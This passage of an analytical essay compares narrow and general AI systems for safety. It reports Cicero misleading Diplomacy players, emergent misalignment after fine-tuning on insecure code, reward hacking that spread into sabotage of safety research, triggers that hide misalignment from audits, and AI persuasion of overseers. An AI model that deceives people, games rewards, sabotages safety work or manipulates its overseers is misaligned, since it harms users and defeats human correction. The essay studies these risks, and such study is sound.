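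Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He first argued that a system's knowledge of people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback that trains it. Garrabrant replied that supervising a system's reasoning requires more human judgement than checking its answers. Shah agreed, and said more generally that feedback on how a system reasons will contain a good deal of information about the people who give it. He suggested, using figures he admitted were invented, that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but increase it by only 1 percent in a sales and marketing system.

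This concession strengthens Garrabrant's point but also shows a drawback of acting on it. Shah thought human supervision of a system's reasoning could make the system much safer, and designers who exclude human models must largely give up that supervision. If they reward only correct results, the system may reach them by methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk and said that the two approaches were dangerous in different ways and that he did not know which was worse.

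Shah also thought that systems without human models would struggle with many useful tasks. In a 2019 reply to the essay, he counted the information a system needs in bits, each of which halves the range of behaviours it might adopt. Selecting the behaviour people want takes many bits, and a system that has received and understood all of them already knows a lot about people. Marklund and colleagues similarly found that a safe objective may have to contain a great deal of information. The problem is greatest in open-ended tasks and hardly arises in chess.

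Despite their different starting positions, Shah and Garrabrant both thought that modelling people is uncomfortably close to manipulating them, and that this resemblance makes oversight harder. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Both doubted that anyone could build a sufficiently useful scientific AI without human models. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore the idea anyway because he was pessimistic about every other approach, while Shah thought human oversight was far more likely to succeed.

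Shah also expected the safety benefit of lacking a human model to shrink as systems became stronger. He thought a science system somewhat more capable than people would probably be less risky without a human model, because it could not plan a successful betrayal. But a vastly more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. On this view, lacking a human model protects people only while the system stays within its domain. Garrabrant also did not want to rely forever on systems without human models.

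### Cicero and its partners

Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero is a narrow system with a detailed model of people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it negotiates. Cicero predicts each player's next moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chooses its own move and the move it will try to get its partner to make. A language model trained on more than 40,000 human games with dialogue turns these planned moves into a message.

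The designers tried to make Cicero largely honest by basing each message on the move it was planning at that moment. But Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it was free to act on the latest version. It chose the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is the result Cicero expects for itself, τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would play *a* after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. A promise affects Cicero's choice mainly through τ, because a person who had made the promise would be more likely to play some actions.

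Suppose a person who has made an agreement would keep it with probability 0.9 and carry out a particular betrayal with probability 0.01. The second term then favours keeping the agreement by 0.003 × log(0.9/0.01), or about 0.0135. If *u* is a share of the final score, Cicero will break the agreement for any gain above about 1.35 percentage points. Its earlier message need not have been a lie, since Cicero may have been planning to keep the agreement when it wrote it.

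Cicero also used its predictions to decide what not to say. Before sending a message, it estimated how the other players would respond, and a filter blocked messages that would make its intended move less effective. This kept Cicero from warning a player about an attack it was planning, so it could mislead its partners without saying anything false.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people and averaged more than twice their score. No message during the games indicated that anyone suspected a machine. Peter Park and colleagues later argued that Cicero had deceived some of these players. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea and then told England that France would help defend it there.

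That example shows that Cicero could mislead people, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew machines were playing. They recorded everyone's planned moves before the negotiations began, then used software to compare those plans with the messages and final moves. Cicero won 20 of the games. It broke a commitment in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of their messages to one another.

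Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. It also checked individual moves, so it could not detect a player who promised an alliance without intending to honour it. The comparison between Cicero and people is probably more reliable than the rates, if the errors affected both equally.

Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. People adopted 10.9 percent of the moves it suggested that they had not already planned, compared with 21.1 percent when another person made the suggestion. In separate games among copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and that gain could have been due to chance. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero won mostly through strategy.

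People were poor at detecting deception. They judged 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. They caught five of the 45 messages that their human opponents had marked as lies. This supports Garrabrant's worry about oversight, since people were suspicious of the machine but still misjudged what it was doing.

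### When one bad habit spreads

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger way that knowledge of people can make an error worse. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that has security flaws, without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics, power or harming anyone. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

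On eight questions chosen for the main test, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave people, and others contained dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*, because a narrow change in training had produced broad misbehaviour.

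One comparison suggests why this happened. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model showed almost no broad misalignment. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant's conduct. In the original examples, the assistant betrayed a user who trusted it, and the model apparently learned to act like a character who would do that.

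This generalisation requires a model of people. A program that had learned only to write code, with no concept of users, trust or malice, might have become worse at security but would not have written about enslaving anyone. GPT-4o had learned from human writing that dishonesty in one area tends to go with bad intentions in others. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, knowledge of people turned a local error into a much wider one.

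Other researchers soon found the same effect. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking could also cause it. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 percent of the time.

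Anthropic's result is directly relevant to comparing narrow and general systems. The damage from a narrow optimiser that exploits a flaw in its score depends on that flaw, but a general model that does the same may also learn to be the kind of system that exploits flaws, and act that way on tasks whose objectives are correct. In the rough formula for expected harm, an omission in one objective can then raise the chance of harmful action on other tasks.

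The evidence is limited because Betley and colleagues mostly measured answers to questions, and GPT-4o still answered acceptably about four times in five. They also trained it only on bad examples, which no developer would do on purpose. But when they paired the flawed code with a trigger phrase in training, and used good code otherwise, the model gave misaligned answers only if the phrase appeared, so an audit that did not include the phrase would have missed the problem.

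The same tendency to generalise can help with repair. Researchers at OpenAI found in June 2025 that training an affected model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely removed the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by telling their model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer learned that it was doing something wrong, so its behaviour elsewhere stayed much better. Both methods depend on the model's representation of what conduct means to people.

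### Persuasion and coercion

Cicero's weakness at persuasion doesn't mean that current systems are weak at it. In a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

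A persuasive system can extend its reach by winning over people who would otherwise limit it. The drug-discovery program can propose a poison, but it can't talk a chemist into making one. A persuasive system can also make correction less likely by convincing its overseers that a warning is a false alarm. The donation result is particularly relevant because people gave up something of their own, whereas in many persuasion studies they only report a change of opinion. Even so, getting someone to donate to charity is far easier than getting an engineer to ignore an alarm, and the researchers had told the systems to persuade people. The study therefore measures the systems' ability to persuade but doesn't show whether they would use it unprompted.

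Persuading people may not require a detailed picture of each listener, only knowledge of what works on people in general. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues studied about 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with AI models. Adapting arguments to the individual made little difference, while training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A narrow system could also learn what works on people in general, and a program trained only to persuade would be a narrow system made dangerous by its model of people.

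Allan Dafoe and colleagues, who want AI systems to cooperate, warned in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that the skills needed for cooperation can also serve coercion. A system that understands what others want can find agreements that benefit everyone, but it can also work out which threats would hurt most. The ability to make binding commitments can likewise serve both cooperation and coercion.

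Suppose a system demands 30 units from a city and threatens to cause 100 units of damage if the city refuses. The system would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. If it cannot commit itself to the threat, the city can expect it to back down and should refuse. If the city believes with probability *q* that the system will carry out the threat, the city expects to lose less by giving in when 100*q* > 30, or *q* > 0.3. A device that made the system's promises fully credible would also make its threats credible, raising *q* to 1. The pump program could cause the same damage by accident, but it could not use the threat of damage to extract anything.

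### What a system loses without a human model

The arguments for removing human models assume that people can give a system a good enough objective without them. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that they do not see how to automate specifying the objective without modelling people. Removing the human model makes an audit more informative, but it also removes the system's best way to detect what the objective left out.

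The rough formula shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Keep the objective and the reach the same, and suppose that a system without a human model always acts on a gap in its objective, while correction fails with probability *f*₀. Adding a human model lowers the chance of acting on the gap to *a* but changes the chance that correction fails to *f*₁. The human model reduces expected harm if

*a* × *f*₁ < *f*₀

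If *a* is 0.3, the rate at which o3 cheated on METR's research tasks, and people fail to correct the simpler system one time in five, the human model helps as long as they fail to correct the new system less than two-thirds of the time. If they fail to correct the simpler system half the time, the human model helps even if nobody can ever correct the new one. A model of people therefore helps most where accidents are hard to notice or reverse, such as when a drug has a rare side effect, and helps less where people can easily stop a simple machine.

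This comparison leaves out any increase in the system's reach, which could be large if the system is persuasive. It also treats all uncorrected failures as equally bad, although according to the argument from bugs, some are worse than others. Someone mainly worried about the average result could accept a model of people based on these figures, but someone worried about the worst outcome could reasonably refuse.

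A model of people also lets a system explain its actions to them. The pump program can record that it lowered the pressure to save electricity, but it cannot identify the one fact an engineer would want to know, which is that the district contains a hospital. A system that modeled the engineer's concerns could mention the hospital before acting. It could also use that model to write a reassuring explanation that left the hospital out, and the engineer could discover the omission only by checking a source the system had not written, such as a map.

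Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive. They concluded that designers should either use human models very well or avoid them entirely. A half-learned human model therefore looks like the worst choice, since it might predict what people will approve of without capturing much of what they want. OpenAI's 2019 summariser was in roughly that position, because it had learned that its labellers liked copied sentences without learning what makes a good summary.

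## Whether to build narrow systems instead of general ones

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested avoiding human models as the alternative to using them very well. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described how developers might try this. They would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it was reasoning about nothing else. The system could work on protein folding or new materials, and it would be much worse at tricking people without a detailed model of them.

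Hubinger also listed the weaknesses of confining a system to science. Such a system could still design a second system without that limit. It would be useless for many jobs, though he thought cures for major illnesses might be enough to justify building it. It also could not help make AI safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

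### Separate services and tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes limiting a system's task but not its knowledge. General ability would come from a large collection of separate services, some of which develop new services. In his main example, a superhuman translator might draw on history, psychology and chemistry, but each job begins with one text and ends with another, so nothing in the task rewards planning beyond it. Engineers develop the translator separately and can test the finished version, which does not modify itself. Drexler also wants services that predict what people would approve of, so he permits the knowledge about people that Hubinger's system must not have.

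Drexler adds that strong optimisation keeps a service within its task, since a system optimised for quality and efficiency wastes no effort on anything else. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a translation system will seek power, but a poor one to the problem of an incomplete objective. The pump program also has a bounded task, and the hospital loses its water because the program uses as little electricity as it can. Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, lists reward hacking among the real risks that remain, but treats it as a problem for engineering and governance.

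Drexler's essay describes how people could direct very capable systems. Competing models propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. In January 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the argument in his newsletter as a shift from thinking about single systems to thinking about an ecology of systems and the institutions that direct it (Clark 2026, *My agents are working. Are yours?*).

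Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposes the most direct restriction on breadth. He argues that nobody could keep control of a general superintelligence indefinitely, and in interviews in 2025 he urged developers to build narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing a disease. One of his reasons is that people who build a narrow system know what to test, whereas a general one can meet situations that no list of tests covers. Narrowness does help with testing, but a narrow system can still pass a test in a way its builders didn't expect. Bird and Layzell's circuits had a single narrow task, and some passed the test by picking up a radio signal.

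Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who lead the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, argue for "tool AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that lack one of the three, such as a broad tool that only answers questions or a narrow one that acts on its own. He compares the difference between such tools and a system with all three to the difference between a chainsaw and a pet tiger, and does not claim that tools are harmless.

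To enforce the boundary, Aguirre would have governments cap the computation that goes into any model's output, initially at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the speed at which it runs, initially at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Tools that act on their own would need a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. Tegmark and others hope to supply such reasons with mathematical proofs, such as a proof that a person can always shut a program down.

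In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. In the same statement, it welcomed AI tools. Aguirre made the case again in the institute's May 2026 podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*. In the institute's summary of the episode, his list of measures also includes limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

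### Limiting agency instead of breadth

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes building AI that knows about everything, including people, but has no goals. In February 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories to explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. That June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, and in January 2026 he told Fortune that the work had made him considerably more optimistic.

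One proposed use is to guard other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the chance is too high. Suppose the pump program wants to lower the pressure in the hilltop district. A theory with probability 0.9 has only houses there, and gives a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. A theory with probability 0.1 has a hospital there, and gives a 50 percent chance. Someone who trusted the likelier theory would let the plan go ahead, but the weighted average is

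0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1 percent

With a limit of 1 percent, the software would stop the plan.

This guard needs broad knowledge, since a system that modeled only pipes and pressure could not consider the effects on a hospital. The proposal therefore addresses the concern about incomplete objectives better than narrowness does. But people still have to define harm and choose the limit, and a definition of harm can leave things out just as an objective can. Bengio's system would also still model humans, which Kumar and Garrabrant argue makes an audit less informative. He relies on the system having no reason to mislead anyone, which developers would have to establish for a system trained on a vast amount of human writing.

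### The price of many separate systems

A general model can be much cheaper than a set of narrow ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a narrow system costs $2 million to develop for each task, while a general model costs $500 million once and $100,000 to adapt to each task. The general model then costs less in total if there are at least 264 tasks. Its developer can also sell it to customers whose tasks are too rare for anyone to build a narrow system for them.

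Drexler acknowledges the criticism that differentiated systems would be expensive to develop. He replies that developers already build broad systems by combining parts, such as vision and planning, and can reuse those parts. A fleet of *N* self-driving cars that pools its data also gains experience *N* times as fast as one car and divides the training cost per car by *N*. These savings are largest for tasks that many people share, so they do little for rare tasks.

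Companies can offer a bounded service more cheaply by giving a general model one job than by building a narrow system. Drexler's scheme allows this because he accepts systems with broad knowledge. But a general model that handles insurance claims can still write software or persuade people, and a user who gets around its instructions may be able to use those abilities. A proposal that limits only the model's assignment therefore gives up much of the protection offered by a system like AlphaZero, which has no such abilities.

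Aguirre proposes making general models more expensive. If strict liability added $2 million per task to the cost of the general model in the example, that model would never be the cheaper choice. His caps would also favour combinations of smaller systems over one very large model. This could work only if governments adopt such rules and developers cannot avoid them by moving to another country.

### Why tools turn into agents

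In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. An agent can act without waiting for a person, and it can choose which data to collect and what to compute next. If a task has 200 steps that each take a machine one second, and a person needs five minutes to approve each step, the approvals add almost 17 hours to a job that would otherwise take a little over three minutes.

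Drexler's organisation of planners, deciders and monitors needs far fewer approvals. A person who checked the plan, the budget and two results along the way would add 20 minutes. Drexler also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, since those decisions are few and important. That is plausible for a company's annual plan, but less so for trading or defence against cyberattacks, where a rival's system may act before anyone has read the first report.

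Even a system that only gives advice can push people to accept it, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 to a city and the council accepts it half the time, while a plan designed to impress is worth 8 and the council accepts it nine times in ten. If the developers score plans by what actually happens, the honest plan averages 5 and the impressive one 7.2. If they score plans by what each would achieve if adopted, the honest plan scores 10 and the impressive one 8. Drexler recommends the second method because it doesn't reward a system for persuasion. He accepts that competitive pressure may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

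Turning a question-answering system into an agent takes little effort. Someone can ask it which action would most increase a company's profits, have ordinary software carry out the answer, report the result back and ask again. This loop pursues profit even though the system itself has no goal. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan ahead, or systems that avoid questions about what to do. The second remedy would also leave unanswered many of the questions people would buy such a system to answer.

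The narrow proposals have an advantage here. A protein predictor run in a loop just predicts more proteins, whereas a broad system run in a loop becomes an agent that can act in any domain it covers. But the pump program can cause harm simply by running in a loop, which is how the company set it up.

### Narrow systems joined together

Drexler's proposal avoids a single general agent, but he intends his services together to be as general as an AGI. Aguirre likewise accepts a highly general and capable system made of limited parts, if people can control the whole.

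Narrow systems can together do harm that none of them would do alone. The water company might, for example, add two more programs. One buys electricity and reduces pumping in the evening, when power is expensive. The other schedules maintenance and takes the backup pump out of service in the evening because there is less pumping then. Each program worked well in tests, but on the first hot evening the hilltop district has neither its normal supply nor its backup. All three suppliers can show that their products worked as promised, and none of their contracts mentions the hospital.

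In 2019 Drexler warned that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for research on how to avoid it. His recent essay addresses collusion. Designers can give systems opposing roles, such as proposer and critic, train them differently and restrict their communication, so that they have neither a shared aim nor an easy way to pursue one. This makes collusion less likely, although designers can overestimate how well they have separated systems, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The water company's accident involved no collusion. Preventing it takes someone who watches the whole supply and has the authority to intervene.

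Drexler thinks such a structure can be trustworthy even when no single part is reliable. Suppose three monitors each miss one fault in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault only once in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's misses are faults that every monitor misses because nobody thought of them, the three together miss about 5 percent of all faults, roughly fifty times as many. Adding monitors of the same kind will not help, so the method depends on finding one that catches faults the others miss.

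One of Aguirre's proposals is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. That would encourage suppliers to ask what else their program will be connected to. However, he would apply this rule only to advanced systems that are general, capable and autonomous, and give narrow ones a safe harbour, an exemption from the stricter liability. If a court assessed each of the water company's three programs separately, every supplier could claim the exemption. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat the connected programs as one system, and somebody would have to decide what that system includes.

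### The question that nobody asks

A tool can also work as intended and still lead to disaster. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and he posts the plans online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model's answer would have been yes, but nobody can take the plans back once people have copied them.

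Wentworth compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if its operator uses it safely. People can see how a saw might hurt them, but they want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, where they are most likely to miss the dangers. Some saws stop automatically when they touch skin, and he wants AI designers to build in similar protection, because a designer has to get it right once while users have to get it right every time. If one use in 10,000 leads to a disaster the user overlooked, 50,000 independent uses have a more than 99 percent chance of causing at least one.

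A commenter on the essay replied that accident rates tend to fall as people learn. Suppose society expects 0.1 disasters in the first year and halves the rate every year after that. The total expected over all time is then

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2

so the risk does not have to add up to certainty. This is a good answer for accidents that people survive and study. It is much weaker for garage bombs, since the first lesson may be a catastrophe and the plans would still be in circulation afterwards. Another commenter pointed out that a design is not the only obstacle to building a weapon, because people also need materials and a great deal of power.

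A narrow system would do worse than a language model in this scenario. Wentworth's model has information about bombs and would answer a question about them, which a program that represented only plasma, magnets and electrical output could not do. Wentworth concludes that an AI needs more of its own model of what people want as the problems it can handle get more complicated, which is the opposite of Hubinger's approach.

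A system that knows the answer may not volunteer it. One commenter noted that a model trained to imitate human writing might be especially likely to leave the danger out. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who could invent such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet. Almost every article explaining how to build one would then come from someone who had missed the danger, and a model predicting how such an article continues would imitate that author.

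The user could ask a broader question, such as whether publishing the plans is a good idea. The user then doesn't need to think of bombs, but if the model says the plans are safe, the user still has to judge its reasons. Restricting access to trusted users doesn't solve the problem either, because Wentworth's user means well. Another suggestion is for the system to keep talking to the user until it is confident they understand the consequences, which requires a system that can tell what people have failed to understand.

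Drexler's structure offers the best defence of separate services. The program that generates designs can remain narrow if another service, with wide knowledge, must critique every design before release. Somebody then has to require that review, and the reviewing service has to be broad enough to check for weapons uses even when the request was about household electricity. The collection is therefore safe in this respect only if at least one service is not narrow.

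### What present rules cover

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for models on general-purpose ones, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models above that level that only transcribe speech, play games or simulate the weather, for example.

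Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These duties don't apply to a narrow model, however much computation went into it or however dangerous its one ability is. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only if their developers trained them on broad data and designed them for general use.

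ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, probably does not count as general-purpose under the Act because it generates proteins instead of text or pictures. Training it took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is above the Commission's lower figure. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. By contrast, a US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 exceeded about tenfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

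Screening offers some protection after a sequence has been designed. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, which can catch a danger the designer overlooked. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were told to buy only from companies that screen, but an executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025. Screening applies to the physical order and not to the model, so it works whether a person or a program produced the design. It is less reliable for harmful sequences that don't resemble any on the list.

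The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems by use. Its high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, such as systems that monitor water pressure. When the duties for that category take effect, they may still not cover the pump program. The Act describes a safety component as something that protects the infrastructure but isn't needed for it to function, whereas the pump program runs the pumps and is meant to save electricity.

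A dangerous narrow system can therefore fall outside the rules written for powerful AI models, though other laws may still apply. Medicines regulators would require trials of the gene therapy with the rare side effect, even if an AI designed it, and making a biological weapon is a crime in many countries. But those laws cover products and people's conduct, and don't require anyone to examine a design program before its release.

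Aguirre noticed the problem in his own scheme, which bases regulation mainly on general capability. In a footnote, he says that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Legislators could extend that exception to systems that specialize in other hazardous subjects or control essential services. Lowering the computing threshold would be a poor way to do this, because strong narrow systems can take as little computing to train as Ataraxos did. A threshold low enough to catch them all would also catch a great many harmless systems.
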